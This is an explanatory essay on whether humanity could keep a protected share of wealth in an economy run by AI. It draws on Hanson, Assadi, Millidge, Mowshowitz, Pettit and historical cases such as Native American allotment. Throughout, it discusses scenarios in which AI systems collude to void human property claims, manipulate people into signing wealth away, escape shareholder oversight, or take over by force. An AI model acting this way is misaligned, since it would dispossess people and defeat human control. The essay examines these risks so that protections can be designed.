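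In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind don't necessarily settle down, because they have inherited the desire to catch up. But the model also predicts that colonists leave a lot of resources unused. Capturing most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for colonists in such a hurry. People who needed only sunlight might therefore live on what the colonists didn't want, much as wild animals live on land too poor for farming. That would depend on Earth having nothing that helped the colonists grow quickly.

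The model has important limits, several of which Hanson lists himself. He didn't examine what would happen if colonies could coordinate or enforce property rights behind the frontier, or if slower colonists with different values followed the first wave. He also didn't estimate how much of the universe's resources the race would use up, and his model fits equally well whether racers burn a millionth of them or nearly all.

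A civilization with good values could also race just as hard as the locusts and become generous afterward. Its seeds would need to carry instructions for what to do after the race, but these might add only a billionth to the data they had to carry anyway. If that slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would arrive less than four days late after traveling 10 billion light-years at close to the speed of light. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Without that limit, even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe. The instructions also needn't mutate as genes do, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

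This is a convincing reply to the claim that selection must eventually eliminate every civilization that cares about anything besides growth. But it doesn't help people alive when the race begins, who need food and energy while it lasts. A civilization that put off all its generosity until the race was over could keep its promise to them only by storing them somehow, perhaps as brain scans, for billions of years.

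Selection also needs many generations to work. Hanson's model has many because the seeds travel short distances. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, in which there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies. Colonists crossing 10 billion light-years would go through a billion generations in hops of ten light-years, but only ten generations in hops of a billion light-years, giving selection very little opportunity to act.

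### Giving every rival the same handicap

Supporting humans puts an actor at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't do the same. If everyone gave humans 1% of what they could have reinvested, everyone would grow 1% more slowly and nobody would fall behind. An economy that doubled every year would take about 53 years to grow from the power use of today's data centers to the Sun's whole output, and giving up the 1% would add only about six months.

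Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behavior in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He points out that coordination in nature is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but tribes compete with one another without restraint.

An agreement wouldn't need to include everyone at once. Suppose a coalition that supports humans starts a thousand times larger than a locust that refuses to join. If the coalition gives up 1% of its growth, the locust needs about 1,000 doublings to catch up, far more than the universe has room for. If it gives up 10%, the locust needs about 100, and if it gives up half, about 20. A large coalition that gave up little growth would therefore have plenty of time to deal with a holdout. But if the coalition stopped growing, it would lose its lead after ten of the locust's doublings, or ten years at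 Binder's rate and ten months in an economy that doubled every month.

AI systems might be better than governments at making such agreements, because they might be able to inspect one another's code or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted to enforce the terms. Nobody has shown that powerful AI systems could do this reliably. Those that could might also agree to divide up what people own, so an agreement would protect people only if enough of its members wanted to protect them.

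Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Making each AI system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough, because the developers themselves are under pressure to compete. They suggest first measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Governments could then see how fast human influence was shrinking, though they would still have to persuade their rivals to act.

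Agreements to protect the human share should be easiest to enforce while every rival is still in the solar system, where signals take hours at most to travel between them. Rivals light-years apart could hardly police one another, but by then leaving people the whole Earth would take so little of their resources that competition couldn't wear the human share away. An agreement is most necessary in the first years of rapid growth, when the human share is still large, and the governments and companies already competing to build the machines would have to make it.

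## Would law and property protect the human share once people have no leverage?

Most people couldn't defend their savings against an army, and they don't have to, because the law protects their property. If the AI economy developed under the same law, people might keep their share of it even with nothing to bargain with.

### Humanity in retirement

Hanson developed this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world of uploads. Billions of them, perhaps trillions, work in a few hot, crowded cities for wages that barely cover the power and hardware they run on, and the economy doubles about every month. Humans live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, according to the book's introduction. They can't earn wages, but as a group they start out owning all the land, shares, patents and other assets the new economy grows from. In *Seek Peace, Not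 Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many of a person's descendants alive. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

The uploads could take all this by force, but Hanson points out that working people could also rob today's retirees and don't. He thinks this is partly because robbing them would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and partly because working people have retired friends and relatives. In *Retiring Humans*, he reports that when he explained this to an audience of retired people, many still thought that only empathy protected them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far abler robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees there need the locals to respect property,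 even if the locals don't share their values or want their labor, and they are safest if the locals settle their own disputes under the same law.

Hanson acknowledges that workers expect to retire while uploads don't expect to become human, which weakens the comparison. He answers that uploads would also retire, by running much more slowly, when their minds became inflexible with age, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways. Retirees also vote, and in the United States they vote more than young people do, so their safety is weak evidence that people would be safe once their votes no longer matter.

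### When robbing humans would pay

The LessWrong essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines whether law could protect the weak in a society without compassion. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a group that holds most of the power, and any recruit might report the plan. Recruits also have to consider that one successful robbery would make the next easier to organize, and that they might be its victims.

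The danger of setting a precedent can be put as an inequality. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and AI systems divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − h). If the precedent gives each of them an extra chance q of losing everything later, the robbery pays on average only if

(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1

which is the same as h > q. If humans own half of everything, the robbery pays unless the extra risk is more than 50%. If they own a billionth, a one-in-a-million risk is a thousand times larger than it needs to be to deter the robbery. People are therefore in the most danger while they are rich, and Hanson's retirees start out owning nearly everything.

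In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi concludes that people would be safer if AI systems could own property. He asks why the other 49 states don't amend the Constitution and take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterward. Alaska's share of the roughly $175 trillion that Americans own is about 0.6%, so taking it would lose them more than they gained, on average, if it raised their risk of losing everything by more than 0.6 percentage points. An AI that owns nothing has no property to lose, so this risk can't deter it from taking what people own.

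In a related *Virginia Law Review* article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could sign contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small deals, and each would lose the benefits by fighting. Assadi points out that this argument assumes AI systems will want to buy human labor. It therefore applies while people still have something to sell, and his own argument is meant to hold after that.

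Assadi also says where his argument fails. A single AI stronger than everyone else combined would face no threat from other AIs. AI systems that coordinated almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace. They might also agree that only AI systems can own things. He thinks the first case is unlikely, because he expects AI to enter the economy gradually, with very uneven abilities, and puts the chance of an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software at 5 to 10%.

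### Voiding human claims only

An agreement that only AI systems can own things is the most worrying of these cases, because it would let them rob humans without weakening their own property claims. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear dividing line makes this easier, because everyone can guess which side the others will take, and afterward the robbery looks like a special case. The line between humans and AI systems would be clearer than most lines between groups of people.

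Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects something like this if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means. He says it has often happened to groups that had lost power but still owned a lot. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed some 800 English monasteries, which owned perhaps a fifth of the country's land, and sold most of the land to gentry whose titles stayed secure. The monks were wealthy, had no soldiers and were obviously different from everyone else. Most received small pensions.

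The essay that compared shareholders to the Aztecs adds that AI systems might respect one another's property under something like a treaty between countries, but humans wouldn't be party to it. AI systems might also take human property without breaking any law, because an AI much cleverer than people could persuade them to sign it away. Even an AI that wanted the best for humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

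Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under the British until 1948. The worst case he knows of is Tasmania, where European colonists shared no legal system with the inhabitants and found no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that people will be safer if AI systems join existing institutions a few at a time. That seems right, but a shared legal system is not always enough protection, since the king took the monks' property after they had shared one for centuries.

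### A thousand years in a year

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, raised a different objection in an exchange that Econlib (2016) published. Hanson's typical upload runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it lives through a thousand years while humans live through one. Caplan supposes that each generation of uploads has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and concludes that the chance is about 40% per human year. His figure implies about a hundred generations a year, since

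1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

and after two years the chance would be 63%. The United States Constitution has been in force for about 237 years, which uploads at this speed would live through in less than three months.

Hanson replied that he had called a comfortable retirement only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers. He concedes a good deal here, because a two-year retirement isn't much to promise.

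Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation is an illustration, and his result depends on that risk staying constant. If it halved with each generation, because respecting human property became an old habit, the total risk would never exceed about 1%. But in an earlier Econlib post, Caplan says the uploads would soon develop a separate identity and social network, making conflict more likely. He has in mind only AI systems with human-like psychology, and he thinks robot-like ones would leave people in charge of politics and business.

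### Owners who can't follow the business

A difference in speed matters even when nobody wants a conflict. If a shareholder read a company's accounts once a year, its managers would work unsupervised between readings for what felt to them like a thousand years.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks humans would gradually lose most of the economy even if everyone obeyed the law. He compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but became minor players within a century or two. Their wealth was in farmland, while most of the growth was in factories, mines and railways. Many of the new firms started with a small loan and grew on their own profits, so the aristocrats had little chance to invest in them. Humans might try to own part of every company, but even today nobody can buy a fund that holds every start-up. Part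 of each new round of growth would therefore go to AI systems, which would reinvest it.

The effect depends on how much leaks away. If the human share shrinks by a fraction L each time the economy doubles, then after n doublings

share = (1 − L)^n and wealth = (2 × (1 − L))^n

with the starting share and wealth both set to 1. After the 53 doublings between today's data centers and the Sun's whole output, humans would still own 59% of the economy with a 1% leak. With a 10% leak they would own 0.4%, although they would be about 34 trillion times richer than at the start. At 50% they would be no richer than when they began, and above 50% they would get poorer. Millidge guesses that existing owners keep less than half of the value in today's economy, but he doesn't say over what period.

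A peaceful loss of market share therefore defeats the small-share argument only if the loss is enormous, and Millidge himself expects people to live much better than they do now. Some aristocrats also did well. The Duke of Westminster's family, for example, still owns about 300 acres of central London, which became valuable because nobody could make more of it.

Managers are a greater threat than dilution. Millidge argues that shareholders already have little control over the people who run their companies, and would have less over AI managers who were faster, better informed and better coordinated. Humans could still own companies on paper long after losing any practical way to make them pay dividends.

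### A very small tax

Mowshowitz agrees with the optimists that supporting people who own nothing would take a very small share of an AI economy's output. Giving ten billion people $50,000 a year each would take $500 trillion, more than four times what the world now produces. If output grew a thousandfold and the goods people bought with the money stayed at today's prices, a 0.4% tax would pay for it. He thinks such a tax could let everyone live "in material wealth we cannot dream of", provided someone stays in control and enforces it.

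Setting the rate is therefore easier than collecting the money. To collect even 0.4%, a government has to know what the AI systems own and be able to take some of it by force, and it would probably rely on AI systems to do both. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would still have the power to insist on collection, and he calls support for people without leverage charity, whether it comes from a government or a rich individual.

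Taxes and property rights also conflict. Mowshowitz remarks that heavy wealth taxes are a polite way of not respecting property. Supporting the poor requires a government strong enough to take wealth from AI owners, and such a government could take human property as well.

A law that applied to everyone equally could still take away the human share. In one online debate, a skeptic imagined AI voters adopting a land value tax and asked how anyone could pay it on a flat with room for several hundred server racks. Solar panels over half of a 1,000-square-meter plot would generate about 18 kilowatts. If energy were scarce, the tax on that plot might approach the value of the electricity minus the cost of the panels. A household of four at the decent-living minimum uses about 2 kilowatts, so the tax could come to several times the value of its entire energy supply without anyone violating its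 property rights.

### The reservations

The United States once reserved land for people who had lost the power to defend it. By the late 1880s the army had defeated nearly all the Native American tribes that resisted, and most tribes lived on reservations. Treaties had promised them many of these reservations permanently. John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, told Congress that Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. That is a loss of 65%, or an average of about 2.2% of the remaining land each year.

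Most of this happened through legislation. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which nobody could tax or buy it, and then gave the owner full title. It treated the remaining land as surplus, paid the tribes for it, often poorly, and opened it to settlers.

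Tribes lost about 60 million acres as surplus land or in related sales. Individual owners later lost about 27 million more to outsiders, roughly two-thirds of all the land allotted to individuals. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Counties could then tax the land, and many owners with little cash lost it over unpaid taxes or debts, or sold it for far less than it was worth.

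The reservations became a target as railways and settlers arrived, because outsiders could then earn more from the land. They took the best of it first. Collier said that more than 80% of the land's value had been lost, a larger share than was lost in acres, and that nearly half of the remaining land was desert or semi-desert.

The U.S. government was a poor trustee for Native Americans. It held land for them while answering to voters who wanted that land. Its bookkeeping was so bad that in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement of a lawsuit over the money it had managed for Native American landowners.

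Promises were also easy to change. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of Kiowa and Comanche adult men to sign before the tribes could give up any more land. Congress opened about two million acres to settlers even though too few men had validly signed, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe.

The inequality from earlier helps explain this. Native Americans were only about 0.4% of the population in 1890, but they had held about 7% of the land in the 48 contiguous states in 1887. Taking that land added almost nothing to the settlers' own risk of dispossession, because no white farmer expected Congress to declare his farm surplus. So h was about 7% and q was close to zero.

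Many supporters of allotment thought that private farms would lift Native Americans out of poverty and that a personal title would be harder to steal than a treaty right. But they also decided how much land a family needed and counted the rest as spare. By Assadi's account, Jefferson had similarly hoped that if the tribes took up modern farming, they would need far less land and could give up most of it without harm. A promise to support humanity that specifies only what people need would invite the same treatment of everything else they own.

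Several tribal claims survived. The Red Lake band in Minnesota refused allotment, and its members still own their land in common. The Navajo reservation, most of it dry land that few settlers wanted, grew. The Osage in Oklahoma divided the surface of their reservation in 1906 but kept the oil beneath it as tribal property, and each member received a share of the income. In the 1920s courts put white guardians in charge of many Osage fortunes, and some white neighbors murdered Osage people to inherit their shares, yet the tribe still owns the oil. Treaties from the 1850s gave tribes in what is now Washington State a right to fish, and in 1974 a federal judge ruled that it entitled them to up to half of the salmon available to catch. The state resisted, but the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979. The tribes' claim held because the federal government had power over the state and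 chose to enforce the treaties.

### What people could arrange beforehand

The reservations suggest some rules for resources set aside for humanity. Humanity could own them in common, and no individual could sell a part and no government could tax them. The terms could name physical things, such as the land, the oceans and the sunlight that reaches them, so that nobody could later recalculate what people need. The trustee could be a body that gains nothing if the reserve shrinks. These rules would limit people's freedom, since nobody could sell their portion and leave.

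The payments need as much protection as the assets. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s, and it pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and he left office two years later.

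To avoid the fate of the aristocrats, people would also need a claim on industries that don't exist yet. A law could require every new company, including those founded by AI systems, to give a small percentage of its shares to a fund for all humans. The fund would help people who own nothing now. The law would have to pass early, because AI founders who already owned most of the economy would have little reason to accept it.

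Promises also have to last as one generation of AI replaces another. Hanson suggests a chain of enforceable contracts in which each generation pays the next to keep particular loyalties. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that this is easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors would keep certain values. The contracts would still need a court that outlived the parties, and Caplan's arithmetic applies to courts too.

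These proposals disagree about whether AI systems should own anything. Assadi wants them to have property so that they have something to lose. Millidge wants to ban AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves, because he thinks humans lose control once such populations exist. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would struggle to do business without property but would end up owning nearly everything if they had it. Millidge's ban would protect people better if it held, but every government would have to resist the competitive pressure to relax it. Assadi's plan gives up control from the start, and its protection would be weaker but might survive that pressure.

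A reserve for humans alone also creates a clear line between humans and AI systems, which makes it easier to rob the humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends the same laws for both groups, and as much trade and friendship between them as possible. Opening the reserve's protections to AI systems could reconcile it with this advice. Newer models will make older ones obsolete, and an AI that expected this could put part of its earnings into the same kind of trust as the human reserve, under the same courts. Voiding the humans' claims would then threaten the AI systems' savings too.

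## Is a comfortable but marginal humanity a good outcome?

Suppose every protection works. The reserve never shrinks, the payments never stop, and ten billion people live in good health and large houses for as long as they like. They are also marginal, meaning they decide little that matters beyond their own lives. AI systems choose what to build, which laws to enforce and what to do with the rest of the solar system, and almost nothing would change if every human wanted something different.

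### Can a majority shareholder be marginal?

Hanson described the retired humans of *The Age of Em* as marginalized, writing that the age of uploads would do to humans what industry has done to foragers and subsistence farmers. Caplan called this a bizarre use of the word. He argued that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them sat on a company's board, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

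Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he was using his audiences' language. People at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the center of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the new economy for a while and direct its spare resources. Caplan replied on Econlib that such complaints were silly, since nobody feels sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars.

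Caplan is right about shareholders who can fire the management. But when one of Caplan's readers suggested that humans would control the uploads, Hanson told the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. Unlike General Motors' majority shareholders, retired humans who had lost control of their managers in the way Millidge describes would be marginal in the sense used here.

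Nearly everyone alive today has little influence as an individual. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. But governments, armies and companies consist of people, so when enough people change their minds, the world changes, as it did when they turned against slavery. If humanity as a whole became marginal, people would lose this collective influence, and many might never notice the difference in their daily lives.

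### What would be missing from their lives?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, only pleasure and suffering count. A hedonist would consider a marginal humanity as well off as a self-governing one if it felt as good, and might prefer direct brain stimulation to material comforts such as large houses.

Many philosophers think this conclusion counts against hedonism. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse to plug in. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, and only about half wanted to leave. People may be attached to the life they know as much as to reality, and if so, people born into a marginal humanity might see nothing wrong with it.

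Other philosophers hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. A comfortable but marginal humanity could have children, music and gardens, but no amount of money would satisfy someone who wanted humanity to govern itself. The verdict therefore depends on people's desires, which AI systems could influence. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, warned that economists treat preferences as fixed when culture in fact shapes them. If AI systems ended up shaping the culture, people might stop wanting humanity to govern itself. Defenders of the theory usually answer that only the desires a person would have with full information and without manipulation should count. That rule is sensible, but a marginal humanity would have no independent way to check whether it was being manipulated.

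A third group of philosophers lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Friendship would survive, and people might know more, since they could learn the answers to questions that physicists can't answer now. But they would never again be the first to discover an answer.

Whether people could still achieve things depends on what achievement is. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that it means competently doing something difficult. On her account, swimming the English Channel is an achievement even though a ferry is faster, and people could go on achieving things forever. If achievement instead requires being useful to others, people could no longer achieve anything by inventing vaccines once machines invented them first. Only about one person in 900 works as a researcher, so few would lose that opportunity,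 but many more would lose the ordinary achievement of supporting a family.

### When nothing needs doing

The economist John Maynard Keynes worried in 1930 that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) revives his worry with data on 417 occupations. By estimates from 2013, machines were most likely to take the jobs that workers found less satisfying and meaningful. By estimates from 2023, which include generative AI, machines also threaten work that people find meaningful, such as teaching and therapy.

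The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Much of what people now do for fun would lose its point along with their jobs. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Someone who enjoys choosing furniture would know that an AI could choose furniture they would like better. Even parents would have to wonder whether a robot could comfort their baby better than they could.

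Bostrom offers five defenses against futility. People could feel enormous pleasure, have richer experiences of beauty and understanding, and enjoy activities for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes and do things whose value depends on who does them. The Independent illustrates the last two with climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do, and making a gift by hand for someone you love. A scarf your grandmother knitted can be valuable because she made it, even if a machine could make a better one.

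Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* adds that technology could also supply the feeling of meaning, which would make boredom an engineering problem. Some people already say that an experience on the drug MDMA was the most meaningful of their lives. This raises the same question as Nozick's experience machine, which is whether a strong feeling of meaning is worth having when nothing important lies behind it.

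Chess is some evidence that people can find purpose in artificial goals. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, yet Chess.com has more than 200 million registered members. Players want to beat one another, and they don't mind that a phone could beat any of them. But most chess players also have jobs or families that depend on them, so few have had to rely on the game as their only source of purpose.

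None of this is unique to a marginal humanity. People who controlled every AI system on Earth would also find that machines did everything better. But they would still have one job with real consequences, deciding what the machines should aim at. If they delegated that too, because the machines gave better answers, they would become marginal by choice.

### People who stopped needing to work

The best evidence on unearned money comes from Sweden, where Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had won large prizes with similar players who hadn't. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after a decade. But an extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only about 0.04 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and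 raised day-to-day happiness by even less. The famous 1978 study that found lottery winners no happier than other people had only 22 winners, far too few to detect an effect of this size.

Most Swedish lottery winners also kept working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found that winners' earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize each year, so someone who won $1 million earned about $11,000 less a year. Sudden wealth evidently didn't ruin them, but they could keep their jobs and colleagues if they wanted to. They had also become richer than their neighbors, which wouldn't happen if everybody received the same income at once.

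In an American trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second and spent most of that time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. This is discouraging for the hope that money alone will make people happy. It is weaker evidence about lifelong abundance, because $1,000 a month doesn't make anyone rich and the recipients knew the payments would stop.

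Involuntary unemployment harms people much more than the lost income can explain. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and, on average, hadn't fully recovered even after they found new ones.

However, *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of this research, reports that unemployed people's well-being rises significantly when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. All that changes is that nobody expects them to work any more. The review also finds that the strength of the local "norm to work" affects how much unemployment hurts. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from falling short of what others expect, there should be less of it in a world where nobody has a job.

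Some of the harm has other causes. In a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some of them paid work and others the same money without work. The work improved psychological well-being considerably more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. There was little else to do in the camps, so the result may show the value of any absorbing occupation. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* finds that volunteering, hobbies and caring for others can also provide purpose and structure, and concludes that people can live well without paid employment, though this is "by no means guaranteed".

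The review also finds that it matters whether people choose to stop working, as a lottery winner might, or are forced to, as when a factory closes. For a marginal humanity, the change would probably resemble the factory closure at first, and later generations would never have known anything else. Nobody has studied a whole population that was rich, idle and powerless; the people in these studies all lived among others who still worked, and most lived in countries that governed themselves.

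### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to this arrangement even if every life in it went well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that the most familiar view of freedom, as the absence of interference, overlooks domination. Someone dominates you if they can arbitrarily interfere in choices you are in a position to make, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person to take your interests into account.

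His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and lets him do as he pleases, so on the familiar view the slave is almost free. But the slave knows that the master could change his mind, so he has good reason to flatter the master and keep his complaints to himself. Humans who lived on the goodwill of AI systems would be in the same position. They might live for a million years without suffering any harm and still have to wonder whether it was wise to criticize the AI systems.

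*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, instead compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail without being coerced. A superintelligence could likewise determine the conditions of people's lives while leaving their decisions to them. The comparison is reassuring about interference, but an AI, unlike physics, could presumably change the conditions it set. If it made itself unable to change them, it would be more like physics and less like a master, but people would be stuck with any mistakes the conditions contained.

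The best reply to Pettit is that everyone already depends on institutions they can't control. A pensioner in Ohio can't stop the army, the central bank or the power company from ruining her, and people in small countries rely on the restraint of states with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that any large enough group of your fellow citizens could combine to take away your liberties. If the mere capacity to interfere makes you unfree, nobody has ever been free. People can reasonably ask only that interference be very unlikely, and a reliable AI might be less likely to turn on them than a human majority.

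Pettit answers that citizens can share control over a state through elections, courts and public protest, so its power isn't simply someone else's. Simpson's argument shows that nobody can have complete security against others, but the two cases still aren't equal, because human rulers need people to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers went to the parliament, but some officers refused to drag the lawmakers out. The 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law, and the president gave way within about six hours of declaring it. An AI with robot soldiers wouldn't have to rely on officers who might refuse, unless somebody had designed the soldiers to have consciences.

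Trammell and Patel think people could deliberately keep some power. People used to get fit through work, and when work became sedentary they started going to the gym. Trammell and Patel suggest that a society could similarly find new ways to share the power that workers lose through automation. People may also have power because they can destroy things, and AI could give many more people that ability. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, he added, the state would have a motive to shrink the human population or keep it as brains in vats. The ability to make these threats would make people more dangerous to their guardians, who might then be less willing to leave them alone.

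Evidence on whether a political say makes people happier is limited and mixed. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer surveyed about 6,000 residents of Switzerland and found that people were more satisfied in cantons where citizens had more rights to vote directly on laws. Foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. But when David Dorn and colleagues accounted better for language and religion, they found no robust relationship. Losing political power may therefore have little effect on people's happiness. Pettit doesn't claim otherwise, because he thinks a slave can be content and still be a slave.

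### Other people's galaxies

Zvi Mowshowitz would happily accept the bargain if he could enjoy it in peace. If he had a thousand times his present wealth, and neither he nor the people he loves ever aged or died, he wouldn't mind others owning galaxies. "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" he asks. By Mowshowitz's account, Patel thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, to own galaxies even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz answers that if every human mind has a right to roughly equal wealth, somebody needs to explain why more capable AI minds don't.

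Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, agrees with Patel that people envy those who have more. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he recalls that taking his first flight at around the age of ten gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin, because many of his friends had never flown. Now people go on Instagram, see strangers on private jets and feel poor, even though they are richer than their grandparents could have imagined. But Thompson doesn't think this justifies heavy taxes on capital. He thinks the same human nature also makes people want things made by other humans, and he expects this to keep people in work. He also thinks galaxies are too far away for people to envy their owners.

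People do care about relative position, at least when researchers ask them. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same. About half chose the lower income. Evidence from Norway supports Thompson's point about visibility. In 2001 newspapers put the country's tax records online, so anyone could look up a neighbor's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 29%.

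The evidence on inequality itself is more favorable to Mowshowitz, who cites a large synthesis in *Nature*. Nicolas Sommet and colleagues (2025) combined 168 studies covering more than 11 million people and found that those in more unequal places didn't report lower well-being. Inequality at first seemed linked to worse mental health, but the link disappeared once the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, though it persisted in low-income samples. The question is still open, since the researchers judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and *Gender differences in the effects of economic inequality on mental conditions* (Kalinowski and Rössler, 2026) still describes economic inequalities as established determinants of mental health.

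The *Nature* result is good evidence that people can be content in an unequal society if they aren't poor, but it covers a narrow range of inequality. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest national income Gini that Trammell and Patel found is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They think full automation could push the coefficient to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, and higher if they didn't.

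Mowshowitz accepts one argument against great inequality, that wealth turns into power. One of his readers repeated his remark about happily accepting the bargain and signed it "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". Even people who don't envy the owners of galaxies may have good reason to fear that those owners will use their power against them.

### A good life as a loss

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects humanity to end up comfortable but marginal if AI development continues as it is, and counts this as a great loss. It doesn't predict miserable lives, because a superintelligence would have no use for humans that would make it treat them like farm animals, and if it cared about them at all, it would have no reason to look after them badly. In the comments, the author calls disempowerment the "sole privileged malus", meaning the one misfortune such a humanity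 would have to suffer. A superintelligence would have ample skill to cure diseases and design interesting lives, but giving people a larger share would take matter, which is scarce even for a superintelligence.

A small share would limit what people could become. In the far future, people might want to grow until they could think as well as the AI systems in charge, but a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computing. Humans with a small allotment could never catch up, and they would run out of matter and energy sooner.

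For anyone with modest ambitions, the limit is distant. If ten billion people gave up Earth's biosphere and used all the sunlight that reaches the planet for computers as efficient as the brain, each would have 17 megawatts, enough to power 850,000 human brains. People content to stay roughly as they are would lose nothing they wanted for billions of years, but those who hoped their descendants would explore and understand the universe on equal terms with anyone else would lose nearly everything they wanted. How bad that would be overall also depends on what the AI systems did with the rest of the resources.

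The essay's remedy is that humanity could wait, even for 1,000 years, before building a superintelligence and then try to keep far more than a sliver. At the rate Ord calculated, waiting that long would be worthwhile, counted in galaxies, if it raised the chance of keeping control by more than about 1 in 5 million. Waiting would also leave the choice open, since humanity could still hand over control later but probably couldn't take it back once it had.

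But the delay would be bad for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and nobody now living would see the end of a 1,000-year wait unless medicine improved enormously without superintelligence. For a sick or elderly person, a comfortable marginal life that began in ten years would be far better than a self-governing humanity that they would not live to see. The essay suggests that few people reason this way, because hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, in which a company freezes your body in the hope that future technology can revive you. But this is weak evidence, since people who want to go on living may reasonably prefer a cure to being frozen. One commenter had turned cryonics down because he doubted that the person who woke up would be him.

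## Does it matter what happens to the rest of the resources?

If an AI economy left a gap in its Dyson shell so that Earth kept its daylight, it would still have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output. Proponents of the small-share argument rarely discuss what happens to the rest, or to other stars. Among people who do, some think a humanity left with one comfortable planet would have lost nearly everything. Others think even one planet may be more than humans could justify keeping.

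### One good planet and nothing else

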